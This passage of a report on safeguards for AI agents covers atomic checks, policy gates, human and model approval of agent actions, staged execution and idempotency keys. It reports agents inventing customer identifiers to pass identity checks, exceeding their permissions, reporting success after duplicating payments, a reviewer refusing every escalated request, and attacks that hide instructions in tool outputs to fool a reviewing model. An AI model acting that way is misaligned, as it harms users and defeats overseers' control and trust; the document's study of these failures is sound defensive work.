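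Rechecking just before an action can still miss a change made between the check and the action. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, tested this on a database with operations such as deleting files and granting access. When they forced another program's change into the gap between the check and the write, 45.5% of attempts had unsafe effects, the same as with no check. Such badly timed changes are much rarer in normal use, but the only way to exclude them is to make the check and the write one indivisible operation.

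Zheng and colleagues then compared three indivisible checks. The first blocked the action if anything in the system had changed, the second if the record the agent read had changed, and the third only if the action no longer met its declared safety conditions.

| What blocks the action | Unsafe writes under declared conditions | Harmless changes that blocked it | Attempts completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
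| Any change in the system | 0% | 100% | 29.0% |
| A change to the record | 0% | 80% | 38.1% |
| A failed safety condition | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |

The third check missed all five undeclared hazards that Zheng and colleagues tried, though it otherwise looks clearly best. This suggests choosing the check by how far the action can be undone. Checking the declared conditions is probably enough for an editable record, but for an irrevocable transfer it may be worth stopping whenever the record has changed, since preparing the payment again is little trouble compared with sending a wrong one.

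With the second check, there were no unsafe writes when the software recorded which version of the record the model had read. When the system relied on the model to report the version, some models gave the wrong number, and 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes.

These results apply when the conditions and the effect are in the same database. A company cannot lock its bank's records while it checks them, so a payment to an outside party needs some cooperation from the bank.

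### Permitted actions that do harm

A gate that works perfectly can still let an agent pay a forged invoice if the amount is below the limit and the recipient is on the list. Bhattarai and Vu accept this and claim only that their gate provides authorisation security, which means preventing forbidden actions. They distinguish this from overall safety, which also covers harm done through permitted actions.

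The rules may also depend on facts that the agent supplies. In the experiments by Sah and colleagues, the better-performing agents broke the rules mainly by inventing customer identifiers to get past an identity check. A rule that only requires an identifier will accept an invented one, so the gate has to compare the identifier with what the customer provided.

Sometimes the policy itself is wrong. *Sapien* has a language model write a separate policy for each task before the agent starts work, so that people don't have to write thousands of them. Dantas and colleagues report that on one benchmark, language models correctly translated only 24.8% to 34.2% of descriptions into a formal planning language. Writing a list of permitted recipients may well be easier than that kind of translation. But a gate enforces a mistaken policy as strictly as a correct one, and a person reading the log would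 see only approved actions.

Version 1.0 of the Open Agent Passport also evaluates each call separately, so the agent that could not charge $500 could charge $100 five times. Uchibeke's example passport includes a daily cap of $25,000, but the policy rules cannot read outside records, so they cannot account for what the agent has already spent. A draft of version 1.1 adds running totals.

Totals also have to cover every agent working on a task. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent with permission to buy one item that delegates to two others, each with permission to buy one. Each stays within its own limit, but together they buy two items. To prevent this, the system must check the remaining allowance and reserve part of it in one indivisible step before either agent buys anything.

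Kaptein and colleagues generalise from totals to whole sequences, such as reading a customer database and then sending an email outside the company. They argue that a rule should judge the next action together with everything that led up to it, and they write each policy j as a function

π_j(A, P, s*, Σ) → [0, 1]

where A is the agent, P is the path of steps it has taken so far, s* is the action it proposes, and Σ is information shared across agents, such as which of them have seen confidential data. The result is the probability that the action violates the policy. Ordinary access control is then a special case that looks only at the agent and the type of action. Checks on a robot's plan can also consider a sequence as a whole.

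Suppose an agent has read data with a sensitivity of 3 on a scale up to 4, and proposes an email to someone outside the company. One of the example policies divides the highest sensitivity so far by the top of the scale, giving 0.75. If another policy, which scores long runs, gives 0.2, the combined score is 1 − (1 − 0.75)(1 − 0.2) = 0.80. The gate can keep a few running values, such as the highest sensitivity and the number of steps, instead of rereading the whole history each time.

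The numbers are less exact than they look. Multiplying them assumes the policies are independent, so it counts a fact twice when two policies depend on it. It is also unclear that a sensitivity of 3 out of 4 means a 75% chance of a violation, and Kaptein and colleagues list the calibration of such scores as an open problem. Their paper is conceptual and includes no experiments.

Some evidence suggests that rules about past events can work. According to Zhou and Zhang, the PCAS system checks rules against a graph of past events. Uchibeke reports that it raised compliance with policies from 48% to 93%. But someone still has to think of a dangerous sequence of actions before a rule can forbid it. Dantas and colleagues found that current guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences, and they rank safety over whole plans among the most important unsolved problems.

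Path rules can also block too much. Once a customer service agent has read one sensitive record, every later email to a customer gets a high score, even if it contains nothing from that record. Kaptein and colleagues note that a gate could prevent all violations by stopping all tasks, but the agents would then achieve none of what they were meant to. For the cases in between, they suggest that the gate can send the action to a person for approval, along with the earlier steps that made it suspicious.

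## Approval by people and by reviewing models

Asking a person or a reviewing model to approve an action helps only if the approver can tell harmful actions from harmless ones and answers before the delay itself causes harm. Most of the evidence comes from coding agents, which write and run software for a developer and may ask for permission dozens or hundreds of times a day.

### What an approver needs to see

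A coding agent will often run the command "make clean && make", which is meant to delete the files left over from a program's last build and then build it again. A separate file in the project determines what the command deletes. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two projects where the agent proposes this command. In one it deletes only the old build, and in the other it deletes the source code and its entire history. An approver who sees only the command cannot tell the two cases apart.

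Wu and colleagues built Caper, a system that runs an agent's command before it is approved, in an isolated environment without a network connection. Caper first saves a snapshot, then records what the command does and condenses this into a report of a few kilobytes, covering changed files, attempted connections and any reading of passwords. A language model compares the report with the user's request. Caper keeps the changes if the model approves; otherwise it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why the command was refused.

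A test of Caper used 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking command ran a tool that destroyed a protected file. Harm occurred in 7.8% of tasks with Caper and in at least 35.3% with each of six existing systems. Each task also had a harmless version, with the same command but a tool that did no damage, and Caper blocked only 1.0% of these. Approvers that relied on text tended to block both versions or neither.

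Caper cuts off the network because it can undo only what happens inside its own environment. Nobody can send a payment on trial and inspect the result, so whoever approves a payment has to rely on a prediction, such as the name on the receiving account and the balance afterwards. Showing approvers this prediction is probably still worthwhile, because predicted effects reduced harm in Caper's tests, though only observed effects also reduced mistaken blocks.

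An approver also has to know what the user has permitted. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, recorded 143 actions in which three commercial coding agents exceeded their permission, as defined by a benchmark's answer key. In one task, the user asked for old experiment files to be deleted but did not say that only the user's own files could be removed. The agent proposed deleting someone else's, and the reviewing model approved. For 132 of the 143 actions, the rule the agent broke appeared neither in the request nor in anything its tools had returned, so even a careful approver could only have guessed the rule or asked about it.

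Yang and colleagues then added a statement of scope to each request, naming the permitted environment, owner and part of the software. The products' own reviewers had missed between 67% and 92% of the forbidden actions, and now missed between 8% and 26%. They also blocked fewer permitted ones. A separate test with nine models shows how the scope interacts with other information:

| What the reviewer saw | Forbidden actions missed, scope unstated | Forbidden actions missed, scope stated |
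|---|---|---|
| The request and the agent's tool calls | 58% | 9% |
| The same, plus the tools' outputs | 62% | 2% |
| The same, plus the target's owner and status | 59% | 1% |

Knowing that a file belongs to a colleague helps a reviewer only if the reviewer also knows that colleagues' files are off limits. These are best-case figures, since the researchers took the scope statements from the answer key and a busy user would write vaguer ones. Stating the scope also changed the agents' behaviour. In 384 new runs with it stated, no agent proposed a forbidden action, so the approvers would have had none to catch.

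### Approving a step or a plan

Someone approving a single step sees the exact action but little of its purpose, while someone approving a plan sees the purpose and order of the steps before any of them takes effect, but not every detail. People seem to treat the two differently. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approved 97% of requests for single actions but rejected 39% of plans.

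This suggests that people read plans before answering, but it doesn't show that they catch more danger in plans than in single actions. A developer may reject a plan because they prefer another design, and most single actions are harmless and deserve approval.

An approved plan may not cover what happens later. A manager might approve a plan to pay this month's forty invoices, and the agent might then find that one has new bank details. If the plan lists each recipient, account number and amount, a fixed-rule gate can compare every payment with the list and refer only the one that differs to the manager. The manager then makes two decisions, one on the whole run and one on the new account, instead of forty.

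Without such a list, an approver has to judge what an earlier approval covers, and models are bad at this. In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, engineers examined the dangerous actions that their reviewing model had let through. In most cases, the model had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. One user, for example, had asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, but that request did not give it permission to overwrite the project's history.

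### Anthropic's approval study

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did not run anything dangerous.

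The testers blocked 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's auto mode, in which a separate model reviews the agent's actions, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the model's rate stayed flat. This fits what engineers call approval fatigue, in which people who have approved many harmless requests stop reading them.

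Requiring approval from both a person and the model would have raised the catch rate in this study only slightly, from 89.0% for the model alone to 89.6%, because the testers blocked only six of the commands that the model allowed. Those six were about 5% of the model's 116 misses, well below the testers' overall catch rate, which suggests that the commands the model missed were also harder for people to spot.

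The study's testers had no project of their own to lose, and people protecting their own work may check more carefully. Anthropic sells the product that performed best. It also does not report how often harmless commands were wrongly blocked in this experiment, and a reviewer that blocks too much would score well on dangerous commands.

All the commands were software commands, so the results have not been tested on money or machines. An accounts clerk comparing an invoice with an order has a more clearly defined task than a developer reading a shell command and might do better, although forged invoices are designed to look right.

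Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded them for harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. Serious harm, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The difference is in the same direction as in the experiment, but users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for different work.

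Many users had stopped approving actions one by one. About half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval, often one broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. At a company that relies on manual approval, people may therefore be approving fewer actions than the company thinks.

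The measured catch rate (d = 0.136) can replace the guess of 0.8 in the earlier rule for deciding when checking pays. For an irrevocable transfer (r = 0.05), with the other invented numbers unchanged, the loss avoided per payment falls from $15.20 to about $2.58, less than the $3.20 cost of the check. The check would break even at a catch rate of about 17%, close to the testers' starting rate. At a catch rate of 5%, it would avoid $0.95 per payment. At the measured rate, a human check pays only when a wrong transfer would lose more than about $2,475, compared with $420 at the guessed rate. These figures assume that people catch wrong payments as often as the testers caught dangerous commands, which nobody has shown.

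### What reviewing models miss

In Anthropic's earlier tests, its reviewing model missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside the company and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. But it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. That is about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

The reviewer works in two stages. The first is fast and tuned to block when in doubt. It missed 6.6% of the 52 real cases and flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions. The second stage reasons about the flagged actions. It cleared most of the false alarms, but also some of the dangerous actions. That may suit a developer who wants few interruptions. For an agent that sends irrevocable transfers, it could be better to leave out the second stage and have a person review everything the first one flags, which would be about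 one action in twelve if the rates carried over.

The engineers also limited what the reviewer sees to the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It does not see the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot talk it into a bad decision. It does not see tool outputs either, because an attacker might have hidden instructions in them. As a result, if an agent asks to cancel job "abc123", the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up that ID or made it up. Yang and colleagues found that tool outputs do help once the scope is clear, so designers have to weigh better decisions against the added risk of attack.

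*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the first independent test of this reviewer, using requests that had a clear aim but were vague about targets or risks. According to Yang and colleagues, the reviewer approved most of the actions that went too far.

Using a stronger model does not reliably improve review. When Yang and colleagues gave recorded requests from OpenAI's Codex to a stronger model, it missed 82 of 84 forbidden actions, compared with 77 for the usual model. With Claude Code, misses fell from 10 of 24 to one, but the stronger model had refused to answer any request that reached the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. Wrong blocks on a separate set of 224 permitted actions rose from 23 to 134.

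Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the reviewer against deliberate attacks by inserting synthetic ones into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the reviewer in response, and the miss rate on these attacks, including some that Anthropic had never seen, fell from 12% to 7%. In another outside test, none of 720 attempts to hijack the agent through hidden instructions succeeded in auto mode. This is weaker evidence for the reviewer than it seems, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without the reviewer.

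By November 2026, interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan started in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice is easier to justify if those changes are rare and the reviewer has not already answered fifty other prompts, but even fresh testers in one study missed about five in six dangerous commands.

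### What EU law asks of human oversight

Under the current text of the EU's AI Act, developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use (European Commission, *Article 14*). Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and stop the system in a safe state. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support (European Commission, *Article 26*).

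This generally does not require a person to approve each action. For remote biometric identification, however, such as recognising a face in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This requirement does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum where it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law.

Article 14 also sets no minimum catch rate. The journal article *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the law for neglecting design and context as causes of the bias. Anthropic's results support that criticism, because a warning about automation bias would not reduce the number of prompts. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers tests ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. A company whose staff approve everything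 could pass a checklist. The company would learn more by copying Anthropic's method and occasionally showing its approvers a dangerous request that would not run even if approved.

These duties do not apply yet because the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) dates to 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act*, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. An agent that only pays suppliers may well fall outside both groups.

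Robots will mostly come under the machinery regulation rather than the AI Act. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the amendments took machinery out of the AI Act's full high-risk regime. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

### When requests outrun approvers

Even a good approver is little help if the answer comes too late. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco, where Waymo runs driverless taxis. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer. Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog. The company had introduced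 the confirmations as a precaution when its service was new, and had not yet adapted them to the size of its fleet.

Waymo (2026) reported to California's utilities regulator that requests began to far exceed their usual volume at about 5 p.m., that some cars stood at intersections waiting for replies, and that it suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, later wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled. That figure appears to count stalls rather than cars, because Waymo's filing lists 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without outside help, but only 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. Some of the stops had other causes, such as congestion, and over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself.

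The delays still did harm. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late after a stopped Waymo blocked its way. Emergency dispatchers trying to get the cars cleared made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, one of which lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold.

Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like a failure of operational management, not of the cars' software. Waymo declined to tell the city's supervisors how many remote operators it has for each car, so the size of its staff shortage is unclear.

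If λ requests arrive each hour and s approvers can each handle μ an hour, the backlog grows by λ − sμ requests an hour. For example, if a hypothetical fleet sends 3,000 requests an hour to 10 staff who can each handle 120, they answer 1,200 and the backlog grows by 1,800 every hour. A request that arrives at the end of the first hour waits an hour and a half if staff answer in order. If demand drops to 600 an hour after that first hour, the staff need another three hours to clear the backlog.

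The fleet would need 25 staff to keep up with the surge, but only five once it had passed. The 10 staff could also keep up by spending 12 seconds on each request instead of 30, though they would probably read less. In practice the queue of cars is limited, because a waiting car usually sends no further requests. A software agent that responds to a delay by proposing another action could keep adding to the queue.

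Answering requests in a poor order can make the wait even longer. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith suggests that badly managed requests could make delays compound beyond what a staff shortage alone would explain. Some of the robotaxis were blocking others, so it mattered which car got an answer first.

### Reducing the load

The most direct remedy is to send fewer requests. Waymo can now mark an area as blacked out, which gives its cars more context and reduces their need to ask. An internal alert also warns staff when requests about traffic signals that have lost power surge. Removing a request also removes a check, so the company has to know which requests were useful. Past approvals are a poor guide, because a type of request that staff have approved a thousand times may be safe, or staff may have stopped reading it. Auditing a sample of those approvals would help to show which is the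 case.

Batching lets a reviewer answer many requests with one decision. Waymo's requests had a common cause, so a person could confirm once that the power was out across a district. YoloFS, a system for coding agents described by Wu and colleagues, lets the agent work on a staged copy of the files, and a person reviews all the changes together before they become final. A mistaken approval applies to the whole batch, so a batch of payments needs a cap on its total.

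Some requests will still have to wait, and designers need to choose what happens in the meantime. Holding a payment usually costs at most a late fee, but a car that stops in a traffic lane may block an ambulance. Smith argues that a car should keep moving safely while it waits for help, or reach a condition that minimises risk. If a car pauses in traffic where a human driver would not, it arguably belongs in a lower class of automation than cars that manage without a driver's help.

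When Claude Code runs unattended, with nobody to ask for approval, it ends the process by default after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in total. Stopping this way is usually harmless for code in a test folder, but an agent that did the same halfway through a list of payments would leave some suppliers unpaid.

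## Staged execution: preparing, confirming and committing an action

If an agent sends payments as it works through a list and stops halfway, some of the money has already gone. If it prepares the whole list before releasing any payments, stopping during preparation leaves only a draft to delete. Staged execution postpones the commit point in this way so that more errors turn up before it.

### Gray's delay rule

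In Gray's account of transactions, a real action is one that nobody can undo. The system keeps such actions on a list of deferred operations until the transaction commits. If the transaction fails, the system discards the list without performing any of them. If it succeeds, the system performs each action on the list. Every action has a sequence number, so if the system crashes partway through the list and starts again, duplicates can be identified by their numbers.

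Waiting gets harder when several parties have to commit together. Gray compared the usual method, two-phase commit, to a wedding. A coordinator asks each party whether it is ready, and if anyone refuses, everybody withdraws. A party that has answered "I do" can no longer withdraw alone and has to wait for the coordinator to announce the outcome. Few hotels would hold a room on those terms for an unknown customer's software agent. In Gray's example of a travel agency, each booking is a finished transaction for the hotel or airline, so the agency can only cancel it afterwards.

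*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) applies something close to Gray's rule to AI agents. Common agent software treats an action as final as soon as the tool returns. Atomix instead holds irreversible actions at a gate until the whole task commits. It lets reversible actions go ahead and, if the task fails, compensates for them where possible. The gate stops only actions that someone has correctly labelled irreversible. *Cordon* (2026) also collects a task's outside effects and checks them together before releasing any, which could catch a series of payments that each fall just below a limit.

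An agent can delay an action only if its next steps do not depend on the result. If it must order a part to learn the delivery date, and needs that date to book a fitter, it cannot leave the order until last. It could instead ask for a quote that includes a delivery date, or book a fitter who accepts cancellations. It is sensible to take the actions that are easiest to cancel first and leave any that cannot be cancelled until the end.

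### The output commit problem

Many systems recover from a crash by restarting from a saved earlier state, but this does not undo their effects on the outside world. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*, by Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, gives the examples of a printer, which cannot take back a character, and a cash machine, which cannot recover money it has handed out. Before a system sends any output, it must therefore make sure that it can recover the state from which the output is sent. Researchers call this the output commit problem. Solving it adds a delay, because the system must first write the information needed for recovery to storage that will survive a crash.

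*Exploring Failure Transparency and the Limits of Generic Recovery* (Lowell, Chandra and Chen, 2000) illustrates the problem with a program that flips a coin and displays the result. It displays "heads", crashes before saving anything, restarts, flips again and displays "tails". Either result alone would have been correct, but no correct run displays both. Language models often answer the same prompt differently, so an agent can place an order with one supplier, crash, and order from another when it restarts. To prevent this, the agent's software has to save the choice of supplier before placing the order.

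Saving this much added only 0 to 12% overhead to several real applications in tests by Lowell and colleagues. It protects against a sudden stop, such as a power cut, but much less against a bug. For more than 90% of application faults, the program could not both save enough to keep its output consistent and discard enough to avoid the same failure after restarting.

### A crash between the cash and the record

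A saved decision does not show whether the action happened. Suppose a customer withdraws $100 from a cash machine. The machine's computer records that it is about to pay out $100, tells the dispenser to do so, and records the withdrawal as complete once the dispenser confirms. The power fails somewhere between the first record and the last. When the computer restarts, it finds only the first record, which fits two different histories:

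| What happened before the crash | What the log contains | If the computer repeats the command | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| The command never reached the dispenser | "About to pay out $100" | The customer gets $100 | The customer gets nothing |
| The notes came out, but the computer did not record it | "About to pay out $100" | The customer gets $200 | The customer gets $100 |

The log is the same in both cases, so no rule that relies on the log alone can get both right. Changing the order of the steps only changes whether the customer or the bank loses money. If the computer records the withdrawal as complete before the notes come out, a crash can leave the customer charged for cash they never received. If it records nothing until afterwards, a crash can let the customer withdraw the same money again. Lowell and colleagues allow a recovered program to repeat earlier output, on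 the grounds that users can probably overlook duplicates, but a bank can't overlook a duplicate payment of $100.

The remedy is to keep part of the record in the dispenser. The computer gives the withdrawal a number, say 417, and the dispenser stores the number of each request it completes. After the crash, the computer sends request 417 again. If the dispenser has already stored 417, it confirms the request without paying out. Otherwise it pays. A small gap remains, because the dispenser could lose power after pushing out the notes and before storing the number. Counting the notes left inside would usually show whether it had paid. A payment service can avoid this gap because the payment and its number are both database entries, which it can write in one indivisible step.

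### Repeated requests across a network

A program that sends a request over a network and gets no reply faces the same uncertainty, with the added possibility that the request is still on its way. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves that checking alone cannot resolve this. Suppose an agent's payment request times out, and the agent checks for the payment, finds nothing and sends it again. That is right if the original request was lost. If the original was only slow, the agent sees exactly the same evidence and also resends, so the supplier is paid twice. Waiting before checking is guaranteed to work only if the longest possible delay is known.

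The agent can instead attach the same identifier, called an idempotency key, to every attempt. If the service acts on each key only once, the agent can safely repeat the request until it gets an answer.

Li measured how often agents duplicated actions on simulated services for billing, email, support tickets and similar work. When the action succeeded but the reply was lost, six leading models duplicated it in only 0.5% of cases, because they nearly always checked whether it had gone through before retrying. When the request was still in transit, they duplicated the action in 56% of cases. When the network delivered one request twice, the action was duplicated in 74% of cases. The agent saw no error when this happened, so only an idempotency key sent with the original request could have prevented the duplicate.

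Only some of these services accepted keys. In a further test with four models, letting every service accept keys cut duplicates from 61% to 9% for late requests and from 74% to 7% for double deliveries. The agents usually attached keys when they could. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first attempt without a key or changed the key on the second, for instance by adding "-retry1". Repeating a late request with its original key caused no duplicates in 432 attempts.

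Waiting was a good substitute for keys when the delay was always 90 seconds. Software that held each repeat for two minutes and then checked got 99% of tasks done exactly once. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, holding repeats for an hour achieved only 84%, and the average task took 50 simulated minutes. Using software to attach keys achieved 94% in a minute and a half.

Agents reported success in 90% of the cases where they had duplicated something. An auditor who relied on their reports would therefore miss most double payments.

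The way the software builds the key also matters. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) calculates it from the agent's identity, the type of action, its details and the time period in which the request falls. This seems risky for payments. A repeat that falls in the next period gets a new key, so the payment may go through twice. Two genuine payments of the same amount to the same person in one period also share a key, so the service drops the second. It would be safer to create a random key when the agent decides to pay, save it before sending anything, and reuse it for every attempt. Li similarly suggests that the software around the agent fix one key per intended action and override any new key the model supplies.

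### Select before operate

A key stops an agent from repeating a payment but not from making the wrong one. Electrical substations use a staged command that prevents some wrong actions as well as some conflicts. It forms part of IEC 61850, an international standard for communication between substation equipment. WinCC OA's *IEC 61850 Control Model*, which documents control-room software, describes this procedure, select-before-operate. In outline:

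1. The operator's computer selects one switch. In a stricter version, it also states the position it wants.
2. The device reserves the switch for that computer and starts a timeout.
3. The computer sends the operate command before the timeout expires, or cancels.
4. The device runs any checks that the command asks for, then moves the switch.
5. In the version with "enhanced security", the device reports whether the operation succeeded.

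The checks can include interlocks, which are rules against dangerous combinations, such as earthing a line that is still live. Some equipment does not support the field that requests these checks. According to WinCC OA, it ignores the field and handles the command anyway instead of failing closed. The final report is also optional. Schneider Electric's *Control Models* explains that only the enhanced versions send a message afterwards to indicate whether the operation worked.

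The reservation stops two operators from moving the same switch at once. The timeout stops an operate command from taking effect long after the selection, when conditions may have changed. The device can release the switch on its own because selecting it commits nobody to anything, unlike a yes vote in a two-phase commit. Sending two messages also protects against corrupted ones. If noise corrupted one message in 10,000 at random, it would corrupt both about once in 100 million commands, and seldom in the same way.

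The procedure protects much less against a mistaken operator. Someone who has confused two switches selects the wrong one, finds it free, and operates it. If no interlock blocks the movement, the device reports success. An AI agent working from an outdated diagram would do the same, because it generates both messages from the same mistake. The second step helps with such errors only if it adds new information. For example, a separate approver could compare the selected switch with the work order, or the software could measure the current through the switch before sending the operate command.

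### Holding an action until the agent's information is settled

*MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies staging to the information behind an action. In its example, a support agent looks up an order and notes that it is eligible for a refund. MemTX stores this note as tentative and blocks the refund while it remains so. Before committing the note, MemTX checks that either the agent's stated confidence or the authority of the source is high enough. It also checks that the information has not expired, does not conflict with another record, and does not derive from a record that is being withdrawn. Once the note passes these checks, the agent can retry the refund.

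In 24 simulated refund episodes, MemTX was the only one of nine methods that led to no wrong refunds with any of five models. The gate was only one part of MemTX, and removing it made no visible difference on the main set of 90 test cases. On a harder set, MemTX without the gate failed every case in which an agent acted after an outdated update.

The gate also checks less than the refund example suggests. It blocks irreversible actions while any tentative record is open elsewhere, even one unrelated to the action. A stricter mode requires at least one fully checked record, but that record can be unrelated too, so a verified delivery address could meet the requirement for a refund on the wrong order. MemTX also relies on agents to declare where their information came from. In one group of tests, agents copied private information into a shared summary and then acted on it, and all nine methods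 failed every case with every model.

### Rehearsals, holding periods and small first instalments

An action based on correct information can still have unexpected effects. *SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) describes a system that responds to intruders on a company's network, for example by disconnecting a computer that an attacker has taken over. The system first runs the command in a simulated copy of the network, or digital twin, to check whether the command would also cut off something essential, such as the only server that looks up addresses. It can gather information freely, but a second model must check its reasoning before it takes a reversible step, and a person must approve any irreversible one.

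Vallabhaneni and colleagues report no test of the simulation. They timed the system's response at a median of 6.33 seconds, but the six stages they list account for all of that time, and none is a rehearsal. Even a perfect rehearsal would not show that the computer needed to be isolated. The system's detection precision was 0.91, so about one in eleven of the attacks it identified was a false alarm. Cutting off an innocent employee's laptop might look harmless in the simulation. The copy also has to be current, because one made last night would lack a server installed this morning.

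A holding period delays the commit point after a decision has been made. While a payment is on hold, the company still has the money, so it can cancel without the recipient's cooperation. The delay is useful only if it gives someone the chance to notice an error. Suppose a company notifies suppliers of upcoming payments, and they spot half of all wrong account numbers within a day and three quarters within two. Holding payments for one day would then prevent half of the resulting losses, and a second day would prevent another quarter. Without the notices, the hold might only make payments late. The gate also has to repeat its checks when the hold ends.

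A company can also begin with a small instalment. If it owes $20,000 to a supplier with a new account number, it can send $1, telephone the supplier on a number it already had, and send the rest once the supplier confirms receipt. If the account number is wrong, the company loses only $1. The telephone call is essential, because a fraudster who emailed the new account number would also confirm the $1 by email. The instalment does not protect against an inflated invoice, because the real supplier will still confirm receiving the $1.

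### Authority that grows with a record of success

An operator can also stage an agent's authority over months. In October 2026 Nolla Health announced a pilot, authorised by the state of Utah, in which its AI issues initial prescriptions for acne. Patients answer a questionnaire and scan their face with an app. Lund (2026), in *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’*, reports the company's plan for three stages:

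| Stage | Patients | What physicians do | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | The first 100 | Two independently approve each prescription before it reaches the patient | Four weeks |
| Two | Up to 500 | One reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | Eight weeks |
| Three | Later patients | One reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every escalation or side effect | Not given |

The pilot first requires authorisation before the system acts, then audits every case afterwards, and finally audits only a sample. To advance, the system must meet safety targets, including 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events, and the state must approve in writing. The contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), lasts twelve months. It forbids the company from disclaiming liability for harm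 from the AI's output, so the company cannot use its terms of service to make patients bear the losses from lighter review.

Acne is a sensible place to start, since a patient can usually stop a treatment that causes irritation. Utah had already used a similar plan for prescription renewals in a pilot with the company Doctronic. According to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI generally agreed with physicians over the first five months. The sample was small and the data came from Doctronic's own physicians, but the state has begun an independent review.

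### What 100 clean cases prove

Suppose the physicians find no errors in Nolla's first 100 cases. If the true error rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)^100. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^100 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.0295

A perfect record over 100 cases is compatible with an error rate of almost 3%. After n cases without an error, the upper bound on the error rate is roughly 3/n, or 0.6% after 500 cases and 0.1% after 3,000.

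The pilot's target allows more than this. If the AI agrees with physicians in exactly 95 of 100 cases, the upper bound on its disagreement rate is about 10%. Some disagreements will not be errors, because physicians can reasonably prefer different treatments.

Reviewers also miss errors. If they catch only a share d of them, a clean record bounds p·d rather than p, and the upper bound on p rises to about 3%/d. That is 6% if reviewers catch half the errors, and it would be about 22% if they performed like the testers in Anthropic's study, who blocked 13.6% of dangerous commands. Two physicians assessing a familiar condition should do far better than those testers, but both start from the AI's proposal and could accept the same mistake.

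The bound applies only to cases like those in the record. Early patients may differ from later ones, an update may change how the AI behaves, and a side effect that takes three months to appear will not show up in a four-week stage. Later sampling may also miss errors. If the AI wrote 1,000 prescriptions a month and five were wrong, a random 10% sample would miss all five about 59% of the time. Having a physician review every side effect helps only with errors that cause side effects.

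For an agent that moves money, an operator could turn the bound into a spending limit. After n clean payments, the error rate could still be as high as 3/n, so if the company cannot recover wrong payments of size L, it could lose an average of up to 3L/n per payment. If the operator accepts an average loss of up to $3, the limit is n dollars. The agent could then send up to $100 after 100 clean payments and up to $1,000 after 1,000, provided that larger payments are no more prone to error than the smaller ones already made. An update to the model should probably reset the count. The agent would need 50,000 clean payments before it could send $50,000 on its own, and until then the operator would have to check any payment above the limit before the agent sends it.

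## Undoing by a further action: compensation and restored state

Some errors are discovered only after an action has passed its commit point. Restoring a saved copy repairs only a company's own systems. Effects outside those systems need compensation, which often depends on someone else's cooperation.

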